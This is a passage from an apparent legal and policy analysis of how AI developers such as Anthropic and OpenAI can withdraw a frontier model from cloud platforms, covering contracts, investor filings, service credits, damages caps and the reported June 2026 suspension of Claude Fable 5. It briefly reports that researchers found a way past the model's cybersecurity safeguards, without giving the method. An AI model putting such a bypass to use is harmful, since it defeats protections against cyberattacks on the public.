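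The deal angered Microsoft, which reportedly considered suing both companies (Quartz, 2026). It did not sue, and the April amendment ended the disputed exclusivity. But a cloud company that has considered suing over where a developer sells its models may also be suspicious about where the developer withdraws them. If OpenAI asked Microsoft to remove a model on Friday and left it on Amazon's Bedrock until Monday, Microsoft could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI was favouring a competitor. OpenAI would do better to ask Microsoft and Amazon at the same time, and for that it needs similar terms in both contracts.

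The April amendment lets OpenAI sell through any cloud. This makes withdrawing a model harder in one respect, because each additional cloud company that runs the model must also switch it off.

### What Anthropic has shown investors

Anthropic has disclosed more than OpenAI because it is selling shares to the public. Before such a sale, a company must file a document describing its business and risks to American investors, with certain important contracts attached. Anthropic filed this document, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026.

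The attachments do not show who can remove Claude from a cloud. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through the 33 exhibits in that first filing. Rijo lists five financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease and two office leases, but no agreement for hosting or reselling Claude. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, which the rules allow for information that is both confidential and immaterial to investors.

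The omission is striking because Anthropic depends heavily on cloud companies for sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that their marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion. Companies generally have to file a contract if their business substantially depends on it, but Anthropic may have decided that no single marketplace was important enough. The 48% is based on where customers bought Claude, not who ran it, so it probably includes sales on platforms that Anthropic can switch off itself, such as Claude Platform on AWS.

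The cloud companies' own filings are even less informative. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November with its partners' filings from that year and found 18 business relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Amazon was one of the four partners, but Google and Microsoft were not.

Anthropic warns investors that it could lose access to its market. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that government actions towards the company could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. This warning covers a removal forced by a government, which is a different risk to investors from a decision by Anthropic to give up a profitable model.

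In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But if Mowshowitz is right about the sacrifices, shareholders who lost money when Anthropic withdrew a model might complain that it had never told them it would make one. A plain warning would give the company a better answer.

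Those shareholders would find it hard to stop the withdrawal. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, so even a cloud company that has invested billions could not outvote a decision to remove a model. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects.

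### The Bedrock customer's contract with Anthropic

A hospital supplier that buys Claude through Bedrock has a contract with Anthropic as well as with AWS. Anthropic's commercial terms for Bedrock, in an edition from January 2025 or earlier, take effect when the customer first agrees to them electronically or first uses the service, whichever is sooner. An engineer could therefore bind the company by sending a test request. Anthropic published separate terms for Claude on Google Cloud in 2024.

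These terms give Anthropic a direct right against the customer. If the customer broke a promise to Anthropic, for example by using Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic could make a claim against it without going through AWS. But if the model is dangerous and the customer has done nothing wrong, Anthropic has no such claim. It would need a clause that let it suspend or end the customer's right to use the model, and its standard terms for direct customers have no clear clause of that kind.

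Even a well-written clause would only let Anthropic tell the supplier to stop. The terms describe the service as "hosted and managed" by AWS, whose servers would keep answering the supplier's requests. In April 2026, Anthropic said more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock, far too many to pursue one at a time.

The direct contract could still help if AWS hesitated. Anthropic could announce that Bedrock customers no longer had its permission to use the model, and careful businesses would probably stop using it. Attackers would ignore the announcement, so it would help most if the danger came from ordinary use.

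### Who loses money when a model comes down

The cloud companies that run Claude are also Anthropic's suppliers, investors and competitors, and their interests in a withdrawal differ from Anthropic's. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft require it to spend a minimum amount on computing "regardless of actual usage". *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) put the minimum for Microsoft at $44.9 billion after Anthropic updated its figures in November. Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google are larger, and both companies have also promised it more funding.

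| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Investment | $18 billion by the end of June 2026 | About $10 billion under an agreement of March 2026, besides earlier investments |
| Limit on ownership, which the investor can waive | 12% | 14.99% |
| Further funding | Up to $15 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity | Up to $20 billion, partly dependent on Anthropic's revenue |

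The minimum payments protect the cloud companies from much of the loss. The minimum in Amazon's ten-year agreement averages about $30 million a day, which Anthropic owes whether or not a particular model is running. Anthropic could use the same computers to run a safer model or train its next one, but it would still have to replace the lost sales. Its customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

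Anthropic warns that missing some payments could put it in default under other agreements and threaten its access to essential resources (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A long withdrawal of its most popular model could make missed payments more likely. It could also reduce Anthropic's access to funding from Google, which can defer some of the money if revenue over the previous 12 months falls short of set targets, Zinner reports.

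A short withdrawal would have much less effect. If a model earned a third of Anthropic's revenue and none of its customers switched to another Claude model, a 19-day suspension would reduce a year's revenue by less than 2%, assuming sales were otherwise steady. Anthropic says it has usually exceeded Google's targets, and Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, so it can afford to suspend a model for a few weeks as a precaution.

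A cloud company has less reason to fear a withdrawal. It earns a confidential share of Claude sales, but a customer who loses Claude can often switch to another model on the same platform, perhaps one the cloud company built. An investor also has reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the developer. In June, Amazon's researchers found the weakness that led to the order against Fable 5, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic*. AWS seems more likely to remove a Claude model too readily, or to be slow in bringing it back, than to insist on keeping it.

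Microsoft has more to lose from a withdrawal by OpenAI. Under the April amendment it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, so it bears most of the direct loss when Azure stops selling one of OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft kept its 27% stake in OpenAI. The stake gives Microsoft a reason to protect OpenAI from a catastrophe, but Microsoft's sales and its own products give it a reason to ask for strong evidence before a withdrawal.

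If a cloud company refused to remove a model, the developer might have trouble punishing it. Anthropic can end its spending agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it, though it can also cancel undelivered capacity from Microsoft. A refusal to remove a model would count as a breach only if the spending agreement covered removal or was linked to a contract that did. Otherwise Anthropic could have to keep paying a company that was running its model against its wishes. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) notes that OpenAI has no public filing comparable to Anthropic's, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could end its agreement more easily.

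A developer could ask a court to order the removal, but even an urgent hearing might take days. The developer could also threaten to withhold its next model, if its contracts allow that. Cloud companies compete to offer the newest models, so this threat would probably put more pressure on them than a lawsuit. The cloud company could still keep the dangerous model running while they argued.

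## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from its own users, three cloud companies and many resellers in one evening. As far as anyone has reported, none of the cloud companies objected. The withdrawal is the fullest public test of how fast a developer can remove a frontier model from every channel, but Anthropic acted under a government order that it opposed.

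Anthropic had released the model on Tuesday 9 June in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in software. At launch, AWS, Microsoft and Google offered Fable 5 on their clouds, and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, offered it in its Copilot coding assistant.

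### From Amazon's warning to the first error

The order began with a warning from Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June because its researchers had found a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government telephoned Anthropic at 1 pm on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Both models stayed online past the deadline.

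At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a written directive under US export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

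The directive covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The times below come from Anthropic's statement, Axios, Willison's log and copies of AWS's notice on two outage trackers, Pingoru (*Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026) and IsDown (*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026).

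| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon warns officials about the bypass |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to pull the model, according to one of them |
| 1 pm | The government sets a 90-minute deadline, according to an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the written directive |
| 9:01 pm | Anthropic has announced the withdrawal, but Fable 5 still works in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |
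| 9:26 pm (01:26 UTC on 13 June) | Both trackers log AWS's notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's script receives its first error from Anthropic's API |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access, according to Axios |

Willison lost access to the model 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, and almost nine hours after the reported telephone call. The engineering work probably took little of that time. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his colleagues were still talking to officials after learning that the government would impose the controls. If the engineers started at around 9 pm, removing the model took about an hour.

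Anthropic announced the suspension before access had fully ended, which would have been risky with a more dangerous model. Willison had read the announcement by 9:01 pm, and his script kept receiving replies from Fable 5 until 9:57. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model therefore had almost an hour's warning. Honest customers probably gained little from the warning late on a Friday, so in a real emergency a developer would do better to cut access first and explain afterwards.

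### Clouds, gateways and coding tools

AWS's notice shows when Anthropic had asked for the removal, but not when the last Bedrock server stopped serving the model. The trackers Pingoru and IsDown both list the notice under Northern Virginia, although it applied to every region. Bedrock also offered Fable 5 in Stockholm, and a customer there who followed only local alerts may have missed the news if AWS posted it only under Northern Virginia. Pingoru labelled the incident "major", while IsDown labelled it "minor".

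Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, so it did not need Microsoft's help to switch Fable 5 off there. The suspension doesn't seem to have damaged the two companies' relationship. Microsoft made Claude on Foundry generally available on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

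Google Cloud left less of a public record. Its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), which cover the platform Google called Vertex AI until April, list the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June but not its suspension or return. Google also uses the page to announce shutdown dates for other models, so a customer who relied on it for warnings would have found no explanation when Fable 5 stopped working.

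GitHub (2026) suspended Claude Fable 5 throughout Copilot on 12 June, apologised, and told users that the other Claude models still worked. Vercel and Netlify run gateways that work much like OpenRouter. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that the company did not know "if or when" the model would return. Netlify reported at 4:25 am on Saturday that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved on Monday, more than two weeks before the model came back.

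Anthropic did not need every gateway to act, because a gateway's requests fail once the servers behind it stop responding. Only a company that runs its own copy of the model can keep it available. In an emergency, a developer can therefore focus on the few cloud providers that host the model and let resellers learn of the withdrawal from error messages, as some did that weekend.

### What customers lost

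GitLab, which makes software for programming teams, offered Fable 5 in its chat assistant. When the model became unavailable, everyone who selected it received an error, and error rates rose across the services behind the assistant. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), GitLab's engineers had to release a fix to remove the model from the product, and users had to choose another model manually. GitLab rated the incident severity 3, where 1 is the worst.

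Anthropic might have been able to prevent such errors by sending every Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8 on 12 June. Since Fable 5's launch, Opus 4.8 had answered requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Instead, Anthropic returned an error that recommended Opus 4.8. This avoided untested substitutions but left each customer to switch models itself.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies not to switch to a substitute model before checking whether promises to their own customers, data-handling rules, validation procedures or industry regulations required them to review it. The firm was also concerned about software that automatically adopts a developer's latest model. A company with such software could have been using Fable 5 by 12 June without anyone there choosing it.

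Security teams had more to lose, especially those using Mythos 5. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies had limited time to strengthen their defences before attackers made full use of AI, and that the suspension reduced that time. Opus 4.8 was a poor substitute for this work because Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 14 June, more than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

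Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the suspension also alarmed politicians abroad. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Governments that share this concern may prefer models they can run themselves.

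Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but it did not mention refunds or credits when it announced the model's return. It is unclear whether any customer sued or received a private refund. Customers who pay by usage would have owed nothing for Fable 5 while it was off, so their losses would mostly have been wasted work. Subscribers had paid in advance for plans that also included other models. When Fable 5 returned, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic did not describe this access as compensation.

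### Whether Anthropic had a chance to act first

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side in a post on X that Nolan summarised. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that the administration reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused its request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Amodei he was making a bad decision. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

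Anthropic's account differs mainly on what officials had told it. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had heard nothing about a national security threat before it received the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic said the directive gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Before the launch, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

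In both accounts, the government demanded the model's removal before it sent the directive, and Anthropic kept the model running until the demand became a legal order. Anthropic resisted because it thought the danger was minor. Neither account attributes the delay to customers' contracts.

Anthropic's reasons look fairly good in hindsight. It tested several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to its contents. This evidence is not wholly independent, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. But if the evidence is correct, switching off Fable 5 made the public little safer, since the same ability remained available in other models.

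Officials may also have had information they did not share. According to Nolan's summary of a Semafor report, the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the reason for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. If the government feared that the bypass could be extended to the model's stronger abilities, tests showing that weaker models could match the first results would have done little to reassure it.

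Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, that commentators disagreed about the motive for the order. Some saw it as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a link that Sacks denied. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. Kahn also noted that the company had confidentially filed for an initial public offering earlier that month, which gave it an unusually strong commercial reason to avoid a recall.

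The reported deadline left no time for a repair. Anthropic needed about two weeks to review Amazon's report and train a better filter, so at 1 pm on 12 June it could comply within 90 minutes only by withdrawing the model. It could have withdrawn it voluntarily and argued afterwards, losing perhaps a few days' sales if it quickly persuaded the officials. Anthropic evidently judged that giving way would set a bad precedent, since it argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

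### The return

Mythos 5 was the first model to return, after the government let Anthropic restore it on 26 June for a set of American organisations. This resembled the list of exempt customers that O'Brien and colleagues had proposed, but access took 14 days to restore and required the government's approval. A developer that wanted critical customers to keep access during an emergency would have to choose and vet them beforehand.

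The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic restored access on its own platforms the next day and promised to do the same on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible".

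| Channel | Return of Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Partly working by 2:50 am Eastern time on 1 July |
| Vercel's gateway | 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud | Dates unclear |

The Bedrock time comes from Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a set of checks by a Japanese reseller. Classmethod found the model listed as active in five regions, up from two before the suspension, and received a normal reply through the route that serves American regions. The worldwide route returned errors. The newer of Bedrock's two API endpoints also returned errors in all five regions, saying that the model did not exist, although AWS had offered Fable 5 through that endpoint at launch. AWS evidently has to restore a model route by route. If it also has to remove one that way,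 a developer would need to test every route to confirm that a withdrawal is complete.

Amazon later confirmed that Fable 5 was back on Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot in a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduced.

Customers got the same model back with a stricter filter in front of it. Anthropic said the filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised Vercel's customers to list fallback models for requests that Fable 5 refused. A firm that had tested the model before 12 June would therefore have good reason to test it again, even though its name had not changed.

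Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale for the severity of such bypasses. The proposal scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It did not say that any score would lead it to withdraw a model.

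The scale could still make withdrawals easier. If a developer and a cloud company had agreed in advance on how to score a bypass and what score should lead to a model's withdrawal, they would have less to argue about when someone found one.

### A government order, a new model and a ready substitute

The suspension is good evidence that a developer and its partners can remove a frontier model within hours, even late on a Friday. Neither AWS's published end-of-life date nor Anthropic's 60-day notice period delayed it. But several things made the removal easier than a voluntary one would be.

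The government's order settled whether the model should come down. Anthropic could cite a legal prohibition, which was one of the clearest grounds for suspension in its commercial terms. The prohibition might also have excused any promises Anthropic broke, at least to the foreign users the order named. AWS had little reason to resist, since its parent company had raised the alarm. If Anthropic had acted on its own judgement, AWS might have hesitated, and customers with negotiated contracts could have disputed whether the danger was serious enough to justify a suspension.

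Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few businesses can have depended on it. In Copilot, the model was off for business customers until an administrator enabled it. AWS was still extending access to more accounts, and Bedrock offered the model in two regions, compared with 31 for Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic could look for misuse of Fable 5 on Bedrock directly, because customers had to agree to share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days. For its older models on Bedrock, Anthropic depends on AWS for that information.

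Most customers also had an easy substitute. Opus 4.8 had reached Google Cloud on 28 May, less than two weeks before Fable 5, so many businesses could return to the model they had been using the week before. They would have had more trouble if the weakness had also affected Opus 4.8. Developers often build related models with similar methods and safeguards, so one discovery could require them to withdraw several models at once, including the obvious substitute.

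Finally, Anthropic told customers on the first evening that it was working to restore access, and it restored access within three weeks. Customers who expected the model back soon had little reason to demand refunds for reserved capacity or pay lawyers to read their contracts. They would have had more reason to do both if Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 was too dangerous to ever bring back.

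## What it costs to break a promise of access

A contract seldom prevents a developer from withdrawing a model, because the developer can switch it off before any dispute is settled. The contract usually determines what the developer owes for the withdrawal. The customer can ask for a refund, a discount on later bills, or damages, but developers' standard terms limit all three.

### Prepaid credits and reserved capacity

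Many business customers pay in advance. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), prepaid credits are non-refundable, expire after a year and are lost if the customer closes its account. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) are similar but allow refunds where the law requires them. If either company withdraws one model, customers can spend their credits on its other models, but a customer who moves to a competitor could lose any unspent credits.

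Developers sometimes refund customers more than their terms require. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered prorated refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June.

Provisioned throughput is a harder case because the customer has often paid for capacity on a specific model. The details below come from OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, Anthropic's *Service tiers*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025), Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput* and Microsoft.

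| Product | What the customer reserves | Term |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Scale Tier | Capacity on one snapshot | At least 30 days |
| Anthropic Priority Tier (no longer sold) | Capacity on one model version | 1, 3, 6 or 12 months |
| Amazon Bedrock Reserved tier | Capacity on a supported model, at launch Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 or 3 months |
| Google Cloud Provisioned Throughput | Capacity on one model, with limited rights to switch | 1 week to 1 year |
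| Microsoft Foundry reservation | Capacity on any eligible model | 1 month or 1 year |

Customers who reserve capacity can commit large sums to a specific model. One unit of Scale Tier capacity for GPT-5.5 handles 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) a minute and costs $750 a day, and the smallest purchase commits the customer to $22,500. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI sells a different product. That product, described in OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, also ties the reservation to a specific model.

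Google Cloud makes customers bear the loss by charging fees for the whole term, even "if the model is discontinued". It advises them to switch models before the discontinuation date, but an emergency withdrawal would leave no time for that, since a switch can take ten business days. Customers may also switch only to a model from the same publisher, so someone who had reserved Gemini capacity could not use it for Claude. Nor does Google cancel automatic renewals for discontinued models. The wording favours Google, though a customer could object that Google cannot charge for something it has taken away.

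Microsoft's customers can move their reserved units to another eligible model in Foundry. As of December 2025, they could also cancel a reservation and receive credit for the remaining term, but only for up to $50,000 of cancelled commitments in any 12-month period. A large customer would therefore have to find another use for most of its reserved capacity.

A rule like Google's lets a provider withdraw a model at little cost, but it gives large customers a reason to demand contracts that forbid withdrawals. These customers have less to dispute if they can move their capacity to another model. Anthropic has also reduced the problem by ending sales of Priority Tier and not supporting it for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

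### Why an uptime guarantee may pay nothing

Under an uptime guarantee, a provider promises that its service will answer requests for a minimum share of the time. If it falls short, the customer usually receives a service credit, a discount on later bills. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), the credit is 10% of the month's Bedrock charges in the affected region if uptime falls below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, and 100% below 95%. For a customer who used only one model, uptime in a 30-day month would fall below 95% after 36 hours of continuous failure. A customer paying $300,000 a month in that region might then expect $300,000 in credit.

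If AWS had withdrawn the model, the customer would probably get no compensation. AWS counts only server errors with code 500, and only for models "available on Amazon Bedrock". A withdrawn model may return another code, such as the 404 that Willison's script received from Anthropic, and AWS could argue that the model was no longer available. The guarantee also excludes suspensions that the customer agreement allows and outages caused by events beyond AWS's reasonable control. Unless that agreement provides otherwise, credits are the customer's only remedy for an outage, so a customer who does not qualify for one may have no other claim.

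Other guarantees are no more generous. Redress Compliance's *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans* reports that Microsoft gives customers a 10% credit when uptime falls below 99.9% and a 25% credit when it falls below 99%. Anthropic promises standard-tier customers only "best-effort availability".

Sergei Tokmakov, a California attorney, proposed a compromise in a July broadcast by Terms.Law. The customer would receive no credits for an interruption required by law, but would stop paying after a set time and could eventually leave with a prorated refund. The same clause could cover a withdrawal for safety. The developer would give up fees for a service it was not supplying, but would not face the growing penalties that O'Brien and colleagues feared would push developers to restore a dangerous model.

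### Damages and the limits on them

If withdrawing a model breaches the contract, the customer can claim damages meant to put it in the position it would have been in if the developer had kept its promise. Developers' standard terms limit these damages by excluding some kinds of loss and capping the rest.

Suppose the hospital supplier's program stops working, three hospitals cancel their contracts, and the supplier has to pay more for another company's model. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude liability for lost profits, so the supplier could not recover what the three hospitals would have paid. Anthropic also excludes the cost of substitute services. OpenAI does not list that cost among its exclusions, and courts usually treat it as a direct loss, so an OpenAI customer has a better chance of recovering it.

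Both companies cap their remaining liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. This protects new customers poorly. A firm that had paid $50,000 when its model was withdrawn could recover at most $50,000, even if it had spent $500,000 building a product around the model.

The hospitals might also make claims against the supplier. Anthropic promises to cover its customers only against outsiders' intellectual property claims, so the supplier would have to pay the hospitals itself. Tokmakov advises firms in this position to copy the developer's exceptions into the contracts they sign with their own customers.

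A claim that falls under an exception to the cap has no contractual limit. Anthropic's only exception is for third-party claims that each side has promised to cover. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement lifts the cap and the exclusion of lost profits for gross negligence and "willful misconduct". Every withdrawal is deliberate, so a customer might argue that it is wilful misconduct.

New York's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994). It read an exception to a limit on liability for "willful acts" as covering truly culpable conduct, not a deliberate breach for economic reasons. California law governs most of OpenAI's contracts, so the ruling would not bind a California court, but its reasoning would favour a developer that acted to protect people. California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025)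 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for a simple breach of contract.

A developer should therefore record its test results and reasons before withdrawing a model, if it has time. Evidence of a real danger may not excuse the breach, but it makes the withdrawal hard to portray as misconduct, which helps keep the cap in place.

Large customers can negotiate different limits. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises them to seek exceptions for wilful misconduct and data breaches, or a "supercap", a higher limit for particular kinds of harm. A supercap could make a developer slower to withdraw a dangerous model if it covered loss of access, but would not if it covered only data breaches.

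### Why a court would seldom order the model back

A customer whose business depends on a model may want access more than money. American courts generally order a company to perform a contract only if damages would be inadequate. They are reluctant to supervise a continuing service, and they can refuse an order that would harm the public. The customer could argue that no other model works with its software and that it will go bankrupt before a court awards damages. This argument might persuade a judge if the evidence that the model is dangerous were weak, but strong evidence would probably outweigh it, because a judge considering an urgent order also weighs the public interest.

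The contracts add procedural obstacles. Anthropic's terms preserve the right to ask a court for such an order, but OpenAI's allow such requests only to stop unauthorised use of the service or infringement of intellectual property. An OpenAI customer would have to ask an arbitrator instead, normally after up to 60 days of informal talks. By then the customer would probably have replaced the model or lost the business it was trying to save.

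An article in the National Law Review lists court orders among the remedies customers should negotiate. A developer that agrees to this remedy should exclude withdrawals made for safety reasons. Otherwise, the customer could argue that the developer had already accepted that damages were inadequate.

### When a government orders the withdrawal

A developer that withdraws a model under a government order has several possible defences against a claim for damages. Its contract may require it to obey the law, as Anthropic's does, and no customer can reasonably expect illegal service. The contract probably also has a force majeure clause, which excuses a party's failure to perform because of events outside its control. OpenAI's clause lists "governmental action", while Anthropic's covers any circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control. Tokmakov warned that if a clause listed only earthquakes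 and wars, customers could argue that it did not cover regulators' actions.

OpenAI's clause does not excuse payment obligations, so if OpenAI had promised a refund for lost access, it would still owe the money after a government order.

Even without such clauses, the doctrine of impracticability may excuse the developer. Under section 261 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a party is released if, through no fault of its own, it faces an event that makes performance impracticable and that the parties had assumed would not happen when they made the contract. Section 264 treats a government order as such an event.

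Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, has a similar rule for sales of goods. It protects a seller who obeys a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. A hosted model is a service, so a court would apply this rule only by analogy. The rule would have fit Anthropic's situation in June, when the company obeyed an order it considered unjustified.

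The order against Fable 5 named only foreign nationals, so Anthropic would have had a less direct defence against claims by American customers. It would have had to show that it could not practicably serve only Americans. A customer that had already checked the citizenship of every employee might have disputed this, though Anthropic could have replied that the order gave it little time.

A customer could also argue that the developer was at fault for the order. The Restatement's commentary counts negligence as fault, so a developer might lose the defence if its carelessness with safeguards led to the order.

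The defence is clearest once a written order arrives, so a developer has a reason to wait for one. Officials demanded the withdrawal of Fable 5 by telephone more than four hours before they sent the directive. If Anthropic had agreed at once, it would have had to argue that informal pressure was enough. A federal appeals court accepted such an argument in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), where officials had informally pressed an aircraft maker to put military orders ahead of airlines' orders during the Vietnam War. But the court relied partly on a contract clause about acts of government, so a developer that wants to be able to cooperate early should make its own clause cover official requests as well as orders.

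### When the developer decides for itself

Suppose a developer tests a model carefully and finds nothing alarming, but six months after release the model proves able to help people make a pathogen. No law requires the developer to withdraw it. If the developer did so anyway and a customer sued for breach of contract, a force majeure clause would be a weak defence, because the developer itself chose to cut off access. It could argue that the discovery was beyond its control, but the customer would answer that the discovery did not stop the servers from working.

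Impracticability is a better argument for the developer. Under the Restatement's commentary, performance can be impracticable if it would involve a risk of injury out of proportion to what it would achieve, even if the people at risk are not parties to the contract. A documented danger of mass deaths fits that description well. The developer would also argue that both sides had assumed the model would be safe to run.

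The customer could reply that the developer created the risk. The developer trained the model, decided how much to test it and earned money from the release, while the customer had no way to examine the weights. The developer would also have trouble claiming that it never expected the problem, because its safety framework discusses dangerous capabilities. It could have included a withdrawal clause in the contract, and courts often treat a company that foresaw an event but didn't address it in the contract as having accepted the risk.

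A developer's own publicity would strengthen this reply. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), Mishcon de Reya's commentary on the June suspension, pointed out that Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as exceptionally dangerous before releasing one. The law firm argued that, if the description was accurate, Anthropic had not satisfactorily explained why it released the model at all. A customer's lawyer could make the same argument in a dispute over a voluntary withdrawal.

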